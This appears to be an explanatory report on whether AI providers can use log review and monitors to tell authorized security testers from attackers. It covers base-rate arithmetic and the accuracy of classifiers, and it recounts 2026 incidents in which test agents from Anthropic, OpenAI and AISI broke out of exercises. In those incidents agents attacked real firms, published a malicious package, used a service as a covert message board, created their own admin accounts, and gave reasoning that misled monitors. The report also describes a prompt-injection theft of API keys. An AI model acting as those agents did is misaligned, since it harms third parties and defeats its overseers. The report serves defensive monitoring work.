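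Counting targets would mislead a reviewer, because a large testing firm could easily work for more clients in a month than GTG-2002 had victims. The order of events may be more informative. A tester normally knows who owns a system before scanning it, while an opportunist finds a weak system and then looks up the owner. Bug-bounty hunters fall somewhere in between, but a reviewer can check their targets against published programmes.

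A report alone is weak evidence of authorized testing, because Claude produced documentation at every stage of GTG-1002. The report's contents are better evidence. A report for a system's owner rates the weaknesses and recommends repairs, whereas GTG-1002's files recorded stolen credentials and the systems they opened. An attacker could ask for a page of recommended repairs as cover, so this sign would probably work best on attackers who have not thought of that.

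Sale or ransom is the most convincing of the four, but it tends to appear after the theft, as in the OALABS case, and spies may never attempt either. A filter for ransom demands would have missed GTG-1002's operators, who had Claude sort the stolen data by intelligence value. A comparison could test for something broader, such as whether an account goes through a victim's records in bulk. Testers who follow PTES's advice on sensitive records should do this less often.

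Continued use of access helps identify an attacker only if the provider knows when the test was supposed to end. A provider could ask approved customers for the test dates in each contract, then look for accounts that return to a client's machines after the test ends or still use a login they created during it. The provider has no such dates for customers outside the vetting programs and would have to guess them from gaps in the activity.

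A fair comparison would need accounts whose clients had confirmed the work and accounts known to have belonged to attackers. Providers could recruit the first group from their vetting programs, with the consent of the firms and their clients. The two groups should have done similar work, since comparing website tests with network intrusions would mostly measure differences between the targets. Reviewers should not know which group an account came from. The study should also include independent testers, because established firms dominate the vetting programs and a standard based on their conduct could wrongly flag someone working alone. Comparing an account with its own past is a separate check, and more useful for detecting a stolen login.

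The comparison should also record how early each sign appears. Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002, and most penetration tests end sooner. If a sign takes that long to appear, many honest testers will have finished before anyone can wrongly flag them, but many attackers will already have taken the data.

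## How accurate log review must be, and how accurate it has been

A sign that separates attackers from testers quite well can still produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are a small share of the accounts a provider checks. Specialists in intrusion detection, the software that watches a company's network for break-ins, ran into this problem long before there were AI logs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system, contrary to what the field had thought. In a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson adds that a useful system may need a false alarm rate so low that it is sometimes unattainable.

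### Why most alarms can be wrong

The argument comes from Bayes' rule. Call the base rate b, the share of attackers the monitor catches r (its recall), and the false-positive rate f. The share of alarms that are right is then

P(attacker | alarm) = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator represents attackers who set off the alarm, and the denominator represents everyone who sets it off. When b is tiny, 1 − b is close to 1, so f × (1 − b) can exceed b × r even if f is small.

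Suppose 100,000 accounts do offensive security work through a provider, and 100 of them belong to attackers. A monitor catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms point to attackers. The table varies these assumptions one at a time.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
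|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Even if the monitor caught every attacker, it would have to flag only about one honest account in 1,110 for half its alarms to be right.

The figure of 100 attackers is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If only one approved customer in 20,000 is an attacker, as in the earlier example of a vetting program, only about one in 220 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. An alarm on a vetted account is therefore less likely to be a real attack than the same alarm on an unknown account, although the vetted account can do more damage.

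It is also hard to check that a monitor is this accurate. If a provider tests it on n honest accounts and sees no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the usual 95% limit). To be confident that the rate is below 0.09%, the provider would need more than 3,300 accounts whose clients had confirmed the work, with no false alarms among them. Anthropic's study of banned accounts had no such comparison group, and one would have to be large.

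Published error rates can also mislead readers who overlook what the rates count. A classifier that wrongly flags only one request in 1,000 would still flag about 39% of honest testers at least once a month, if each sends 500 requests in that time and the errors fall at random. A provider that investigated at the first flag would be investigating honest customers most of the time.

### How much one sign is worth

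The same arithmetic is easier with likelihood ratios. The monitor in the example flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest testers, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90. The odds that an account belongs to an attacker rise from 1 to 999 before the alarm to 90 to 999 after it, which is a probability of 8%, as before.

Lateral movement is a much weaker sign. If 3% of honest testers use the model for it, against 6.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned, seeing it raises the odds that an account is an attacker's only about 2.2 times, to about 1 in 460. In the population of 100,000, a filter for it would pick out six or seven attackers and about 3,000 honest testers. The provider learns almost nothing from not seeing it, because 93.5% of attackers and 97% of testers would not show it.

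To bring the odds to even, a sign must be about 999 times as common among attackers as among honest testers. A sign that honest testers hardly ever show can reach that ratio even if most attackers don't show it either, so such signs are worth looking for. Suppose one attacker in ten asks the model how much ransom stolen data would bring, and one honest tester in 10,000 does, perhaps for a staged extortion exercise, which gives a ratio of 1,000. A filter for such requests would pick out ten attackers and ten testers, and a reviewer could read all 20 files in a day or two, though the filter would miss the other 90 attackers.

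Reviewers can multiply the ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent within each group. Technical signs usually aren't independent. For example, someone who moves between machines has nearly always collected passwords first, whether or not a client hired them, so counting both signs would count one fact twice. Talk of ransom and a list of unrelated targets seem closer to independent, although a criminal gang would tend to show both.

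### What to do with a doubtful alarm

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. Closing every flagged account would remove 90 attackers and shut out 999 honest testers, which does more good than harm if removing one attacker prevents more than 11 times the damage that one wrongful closure causes. The attacker in the OALABS case broke into at least 14 companies, so that condition might well hold. But the provider would have to be willing to disrupt a week of work for 11 testers for each attacker it removed, when it could respond in less harmful ways.

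A provider can use a slower, more careful check on flagged accounts only. If this second check also catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest testers, it leaves 81 attackers and about ten testers, so 89% of the accounts still flagged belong to attackers. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both look for exploit code, they will flag the same honest testers. A useful second check relies on different evidence, such as whether a client exists.

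*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for company networks. Acting on every signal is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes rules based on waiting time as a compromise. For an AI provider, this could mean waiting for a second sign before acting, though an attacker could keep working in the meantime.

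When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more deeply with software and sometimes by hand. The company can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocks, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. The invitation seems especially well suited to an 8% alarm, since an honest tester would have to provide evidence and would lose some time but not their livelihood. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in dual-use work, and that the company's automated systems may flag some valuable defensive uses.

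### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI screens GPT-5.6 conversations in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model identifies the kind of threat the answer might serve and blocks high-risk answers. For the two largest GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also watches patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer midway while a separate check runs.

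On OpenAI's cybersecurity test set, the system caught 80.6% of the material it should have flagged. The figure was 74.9% for users' prompts and 79.8% for the model's answers. On the equivalent biology test it caught 94.8%, so cybersecurity is the harder of the two areas for this system.

The test set was deliberately difficult, so recall on easier material could be higher. It combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of behaviour not found in real traffic. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples.

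These figures measure whether the system recognizes risky content, not whether it recognizes a lack of permission. If a hired tester had written one of the prompts, flagging it would still have counted as a success. A small, innocent-looking step in a real attack might not have counted as something to catch. OpenAI's table of monitor performance gives only recall, and the missing false-positive rate would matter more even if 80.6% were also the share of attackers the system caught. In the invented population, cutting recall from 90% to 80.6% lowers the share of correct alarms only from 8.3% to 7.5%, while a tenfold change in the false-positive rate would change that share far more.

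OpenAI also reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The increase could come from better detection, more refusals of honest work, or both. The company acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for honest users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI built its test set in the same way and found that the monitor's reasoning model performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. The larger improvement was in Astra's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models wrote those prompts to get past refusals, so the result shows that Astra is harder to trick, but not how often it turns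 away honest testers. OpenAI warns that the new safeguards may occasionally stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security, but gives no rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the closest thing to a false-positive rate. For Daybreak Blue, the vetted tier for defensive work, it lists how often the models completed tasks that OpenAI uses to check that its safeguards still allow useful defence.

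| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue access | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | GPT-6 Astra, Blue access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An honest red team with ordinary access would therefore get GPT-6 Astra to finish about one task in 14. With Blue access, the model would finish about three in four. The model and the tasks are the same in both columns. The results differ because OpenAI changed how much the safeguards allow, based on evidence it had collected outside the log, and not because the safeguards became better at recognizing permission.

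### Tests in which the provider knew the limits

A provider seldom knows what a customer's client has agreed to, but it sets the limits itself when it tests its own models. Several such tests went wrong in 2026, and they are rare evidence of how well log review works when it is already clear what was permitted.

The incidents at Anthropic happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an AI security company. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, so no real organization's system was a legitimate target. But a misconfiguration left internet access on, and neither company knew. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic started searching its test transcripts on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

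In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose domain had the same name. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

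Anthropic contacted two of the three affected organizations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. By contrast, PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic learned of the upload only through the July review.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a much lower base rate than in the invented example. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 1,400 false alarms to find them. Anthropic could find them in a day because its reviewers looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet, which was supposed to be impossible. Looking for attacks would not have singled them out, because the exercise was to attack and every run looked like one.

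The AI agent Anthropic had relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the incidents. One transcript in the set contained a fourth incident, from January.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked out its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup prevented this. It then found the open internet and got into a third party's system, where it retrieved a stored password and used it to gain administrator access. It also changed account settings and read one person's private information. The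 run ended when its computing budget ran out. Only 1% of the model's recorded reasoning mentioned that the system might belong to an unrelated party, so a reviewer who skimmed for signs of doubt would probably have missed those passages.

In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. Software first looked for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the transcripts it read, people would have had 920 to check.

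A provider could not copy this method for its customers, because hired testers attack public addresses all the time and a filter for internet access would select most of them. The method would work only if the provider had a list of the addresses each client had approved and could search for any address not on it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, but it found the other three within a day of starting to look. Most of the delay occurred because nobody was looking, and Anthropic lists real-time monitoring and more thorough transcript review among the measures that could have helped.

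### How the reviewers misread Mythos 5

Even after it had the right transcripts, Anthropic drew a conclusion that it later withdrew. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. It based this on repeated statements in Claude's written reasoning, and by September it thought it should not have relied on those alone.

Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript after changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged possible harm but carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier conversation, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now describes the original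 reasoning as biased towards whatever let the task continue.

The reviewers made the same kind of mistake as models that accept a user's story about a client. They took an explanation in the log as evidence of what was going on. The problem is harder with a human customer, because nobody can rerun the customer with different evidence.

### What the automated checks would have flagged

Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for these exercises, so it later ran several of those safeguards on the first three incidents to see how they would have responded.

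| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which can deny an agent's risky actions | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor that reads actions and reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, probably only because the model described the harm itself |

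The cyber classifiers look by far the best. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words) of each transcript, before Claude had acted, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only Claude's actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would have stopped all three incidents.

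But many of those flags came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing what Anthropic had asked. The classifiers flagged permitted and forbidden hacking alike, so a flag is little help in telling whether the hacking was permitted. Anthropic does not use them in its hacking tests because they flag so much. This may be the right design for the general public, since the classifiers exist to stop hacking no matter who asks for it. A provider monitoring an approved testing firm would need a different tool.

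The other two checks made errors because they took account of context. Anthropic had told the auto-mode classifier not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise. The internal research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, which may be why the classifier let 93% of the model's actions through. The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%.

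But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged none of the commands or results, and would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. As with the Mythos 5 result, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol found that monitors that could see the model's actions were much better at spotting sabotage than monitors that saw only its reasoning. A sensible arrangement would be to run one check with the reasoning and one without, and to review any case that either flags. That would add false positives, which matter less for a company's own test runs than for customers.

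### Alarms that people explained away

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms well before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the people who responded did not understand what the alarms meant. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, AI agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory this way and reaching the internet when it should not have.

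On June 27 a security tool detected one of the agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, another alert led responders to an administrator account that the agents had created for themselves. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations on July 7, but agents found another way out the next day.

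The report does not explain why the June alert seemed tolerable. A possible reason is that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so responders had an innocent explanation for what they saw. They correctly believed that the activity came from an authorized evaluation, but were wrong about whether the evaluation was staying within its limits. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection did not appreciate the message board or its significance at the time.

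The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI's announcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI began a new investigation after an alert about unusual account activity. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, and its records contained OpenAI's Artifactory address.

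The two companies settled the question by comparing their information. OpenAI could tell from its logs which agent had done what. Hugging Face knew that nobody had permission to be on its servers, so it did not have to consider whether the intruder might be a legitimate tester.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident a few days later, and it resembles a customer's log more closely because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. About one run in 12 therefore included such an action, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. AISI says that some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within its limits.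 Base rates can evidently vary a great deal with how the work is set up.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of July 28, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had shut everything down within about an hour. A red team might have good reasons to use Tor, so the traffic alone was weak evidence of an attack, but it gave the team a reason to read the agent's transcript.

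| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August, after an earlier search had missed it |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Claude model | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on July 24, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 |
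| AISI's exercise | July 25–28, 2026 | AISI's security team, on July 28 |

### What has changed since

All three organizations now plan to review more activity while it is happening. AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an exercise's limits, and will require a reason for giving agents internet access. Anthropic has built monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It is also running an extra classifier on its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at similar cases, while it works to make the offline monitor harder to mislead. Outside companies that run unreleased models without safeguards must meet new requirements. METR's investigation, which has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, may show whether Anthropic's searches missed anything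 else.

OpenAI now monitors every internal use of Astra models that involves tools, including the model's reasoning, and the system pages people who can stop the work. In September it extended a version of this monitoring to customers, at "significant compute cost" according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The customer version compares what an agent does with what the user asked for, and can pause or end a conversation. It is suited to an authorized test in which the agent goes beyond the intended limits, because the user's instructions show what those limits are. It would not help against a user who lies about having a client, since the agent would be following instructions.

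OpenAI describes gaps in the system. It runs alongside the agent's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older interfaces, and for some other requests it cannot connect separate steps into one history. GPT-6 Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes that part of the record less useful to a monitor.

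OpenAI's business customers can have the alerts sent to their own security teams. A testing firm that receives one can compare the agent's actions with the contract, which OpenAI has probably never seen.

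## Misuse by approved customers and by thieves using their accounts

An alert sent to a testing firm's own security team helps only if the firm is honest and its own staff are using the account. The account details are still genuine when a thief has taken over the account or an employee has picked a target without permission. After a theft, the innocent customer can tell the provider that the work was not theirs, but a dishonest insider will claim it was authorized.

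### Attacks that ran on other people's keys

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), labelled GTG-50029, who used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations in the campaign. The stolen data included party donors' records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

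The campaign ran for a month, entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist had written a scanner that searched public software packages for keys developers had left in them by mistake, and checked which ones still worked. Another program spread the requests across the working keys, so each owner's account contained the owner's ordinary traffic mixed with part of the attack.

Other groups took keys from organizations they had already broken into. Affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) used one stolen key for the three weeks of attacks that included the attack on the French retail chain. During that time, they also used Claude to keep attacking a nonprofit and to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards.

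A Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, attacked AI companies. It planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, and the system disclosed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. GTG-50020 then automatically switched its own work to those keys and kept attacking the vendor, along with unrelated targets. A second campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The actor wanted an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic but never got it.

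The attack on the vendor would be especially hard to interpret from a log. The vendor owned both the account and the target, as it would in an authorized internal test. Even a check that the customer controls the target's domain could have passed.

Anthropic says criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks that the provider bills to the key's owner and records as the owner's activity. The owners in these cases may not have had approval for security work, so the cases are direct evidence about hijacked accounts in general but only indirect evidence about approved ones. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models.

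### Resold access

Many people who use stolen access buy it from resellers, who replace each key as it runs out. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarizes a Google report on one such service, Jet Night, which offers unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a finding by the security company Bitsight that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

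*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant sometimes found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms on several continents. According to David, some victims lost $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access.

Some resellers also cheat their buyers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap Claude access, sent customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. It sold those logins to other resellers, so criminals could end up using the victims' accounts.

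Resale also undermines account-level monitoring, which assumes that each account belongs to one user or team. A stolen key may carry requests from dozens of buyers, and one buyer may use several keys in a week. A reviewer who reads one account's history therefore sees a mixture of unrelated requests and only part of each attacker's activity. The mixture is itself a clue to theft, since few customers ask for a school essay, a phishing page and a network scan within an hour. But a legitimate company that builds a public chatbot on the model may produce a similar mixture.

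### The theft that METR did not notice

An attacker stole an API key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in March 2026. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) reports that a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. A software flaw disabled the login without warning, which left the control panel open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the panel and asked one of the agents for its API key.

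The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR did not notice at first because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing, the key had no spending cap, and the provider had given METR the credits for free, so there was no unexpectedly large bill. The stolen key worked only for publicly available models.

The METR case is one of the few real tests of whether unusual activity stands out on an account that is always busy, and the activity went unnoticed for a while. A small company would have noticed spending of $29,000 a day almost at once. METR's staff think about AI misuse professionally, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the delay.

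### How employers look for insiders

Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI providers did. Employees are authorized to use their company's systems, so software that looks for break-ins misses an accountant who copies the client list before resigning. Insider-threat detection instead looks for changes in employees' behavior.

The usual method starts by counting each person's activities per day, such as logins outside office hours, files copied to USB drives, emails to outside addresses and websites visited. The software uses several weeks or months of these counts to form a baseline for that person. It then gives each new day an anomaly score, a measure of how far the day departs from the baseline. The simplest version is

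anomaly score = (today's count − the usual count) ÷ the usual day-to-day variation

where the variation is normally the standard deviation. Someone who copies about five files a day, with a standard deviation of three, and then copies 80 scores (80 − 5) ÷ 3 = 25. Investigators start with the highest scores.

A personal baseline can mislead when people change projects, because innocent work then looks unusual, and when an employee has been stealing from the start, because the baseline includes the theft. Comparing people with their peers helps in both cases. If the whole finance department worked late this week, one accountant's late logins mean little. A long-term thief's activity may match their own past but differ from that of colleagues with the same job. More elaborate systems learn the order in which people usually do things, or combine dozens of counts into one score, but they still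 compare people with their own past and with their peers.

Companies rarely publish examples of real insiders, so much of the research on such systems uses artificial data from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A program simulates about 17 months of logins, emails, file copies and web browsing at an invented company, and adds employees who follow a script for misbehaving. A widely used version, release 4.2, has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious. Release 6.2 is closer to reality, with only five malicious employees out of 4,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest employees in that release would raise about 40 false alarms to find at most five people.

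In one script, an employee who never used USB drives or worked late starts doing both and uploads files to WikiLeaks. In another, an employee browses job sites and then copies far more data than usual before leaving for a competitor. In a third, a resentful system administrator captures the supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to the whole company under the supervisor's name.

High accuracy on this data is weaker evidence than it appears. The same program generated both the honest and the malicious days, so the honest employees are probably more regular than real people, and a detector trained and tested on the same release may succeed mostly by learning quirks of the simulation. A more basic limitation for AI providers is that the scripted insiders start doing things outside their jobs, but an approved penetration tester can attack the wrong company while doing the same kind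 of work as usual.

### The same thief on two accounts

The method also works fairly well on a stolen account whose owner does ordinary work. Suppose a thief uses an account to make 300 connections a day to machines outside the owner's company. The invented figures below compare how this would affect a web developer's account and a red team's.

| Account | Usual connections per day | Usual variation | Connections with the thief's added | Anomaly score |
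|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer | 40 | 15 | 340 | 20 |
| Red team | 2,000 | 900 | 2,300 | 0.3 |

The developer's account scores 20, which would put it near the top of any list. The same activity on the red team's account is well within the normal range. Comparing the red team with its peers does not help, because other red teams also make thousands of connections.

The kind of activity matters more than the amount. On the web designer's account in the OALABS case, even one small network scan would have departed from the account's history. Checking the kind of activity is also the best defense against the hacktivist's trick of spreading work over many keys. If an owner sends 10,000 requests a day and the number varies by 2,000, an extra 12,000 would be obvious, but spreading them over 12 keys adds only 1,000 to each, which is within the normal variation. A monitor that counts requests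 would miss them, but one that sorts requests by type could still find a few exploit requests on a key normally used to answer questions about furniture deliveries.

Attack activity on a red team's account is not unusual in amount or type, so a provider has to look for signs that a different person is using the account. A thief may connect from an unfamiliar network or device, work at different hours, write in another language or use another agent program. Usage records do contain this kind of information, since Anthropic could infer Chinese office hours from the timing of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. But honest red teams also set off many false alarms, because they travel to clients, hire subcontractors and leave agents running overnight, and some connect through relays so that the client's defenders can't recognize them.

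The choice of targets might also change. A firm that has tested three British banks all month and suddenly attacks a Brazilian hospital has either won a new client or lost control of its account. The log can't show which, but the provider could find out by calling the firm. Asking is especially useful in cases of theft, because the account's owner wants to know about it. The provider doesn't need to be very confident before asking, since the question takes an honest customer only a few minutes to answer.

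### Security professionals who attacked

Insiders are harder to study because there are few known cases, and the best-documented one did not involve AI. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes three men who worked in cybersecurity and spent much of 2023 attacking American companies. According to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*, Ryan Goldberg worked at the incident-response firm Sygnia and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint. The third man, Angelo Martino, was Martin's colleague.

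The three agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom in return for its ransomware and extortion platform. Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* lists five targets: a medical-device company, a pharmaceutical firm, a doctor's office, an engineering company and a drone manufacturer. Only the medical-device company paid. It was asked for roughly $10 million and paid about $1.27 million. In April 2026, a judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each.

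The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that BlackCat's operators also paid Martino for the negotiating positions of five DigitalMint clients, all ransomware victims he was supposed to be helping. In July he received a 70-month prison sentence. DigitalMint denied wrongdoing, dismissed both employees and cooperated with the investigation.

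Vetting by occupation would probably have passed all three men, since they held real jobs in the field. If they had used an approved AI account, monitoring might have caught the ransomware attacks, because the men's jobs were defensive. Peer comparison is designed to flag a negotiator who asks for help moving through a company's network, since other negotiators don't do that. The same request would have been routine if the men had been penetration testers. Selling a client's negotiating position would have left nothing in a usage log, because it takes one message to the gang and no help from an AI model.

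An insider at a testing firm may differ from honest colleagues only in the target, and sometimes even the target is legitimate. The ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have received bug-bounty payments from extortion victims also seems to have studied published bounty reports to learn about targets. If the claim is true, the companies had invited outsiders to look for flaws, and the affiliate broke the rules by what they did with the access. Checking targets against a permitted list would have raised no alarm, and only the data theft or the extortion would have exposed the affiliate.

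### FIN7's testing firms

Sometimes the whole firm is fraudulent. FIN7, a criminal group that has stolen more than 20 million payment-card records in the US, set up a company, Combi Security, to recruit staff. Combi claimed to be a leading international provider of penetration testing, according to court documents cited in The Hacker News' *FIN7 Supervisor Gets 7-Year Jail Term* (2021). The Justice Department's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years* says that Combi had a phony website and no legitimate customers. Fedir Hladyr, the manager in that case, had joined through Combi and admitted that he quickly realized it was a front.

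After investigators exposed Combi, FIN7 started another firm, Bastion Secure. In Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware*, a person who went through the hiring process describes an ordinary interview by text message, practice assignments, a contract and a confidentiality agreement. The advertised jobs paid $800 to $1,200 a month, a normal starting salary for the region and far less than a criminal partner's share of a ransom.

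The first real assignment was to collect information about a "client's" administrators, shared files and backups. The firm supplied access to the network but no legal documents. It required the recruit to use tools that avoided detection and threatened a heavy fine for installing antivirus software. By then the recruit was suspicious, and analysts found that the firm's software was disguised FIN7 malware.

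A provider's document checks would probably have stopped Bastion Secure. Its website was largely a copy of a real security company's, one of its addresses had belonged to a closed business, and Hong Kong's public registry had no record of the company at its Hong Kong address. A more patient group could register a firm, wait a year and hire staff with genuine certificates, which would prove that the testers were skilled but not show who the clients were.

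The recruits are an unusual case for log review because someone hired by Bastion could write in a prompt that the work was an authorized job for a client and sincerely believe it. Looking for signs of lying would be useless, and so would comparing the account with the person's past behaviour, which would be that of an honest administrator. A model that asks for the scope document could help. Criminals in the Talos logs just repeated their story when a model asked, but an unwitting employee might ask the boss for the document, fail to get it and realize that the job was not authorized.

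### Access that spreads beyond the approved people

A third kind of misuse of approved access falls between theft and insider misuse. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Its anonymous source provided evidence including documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They located the model with the help of details from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

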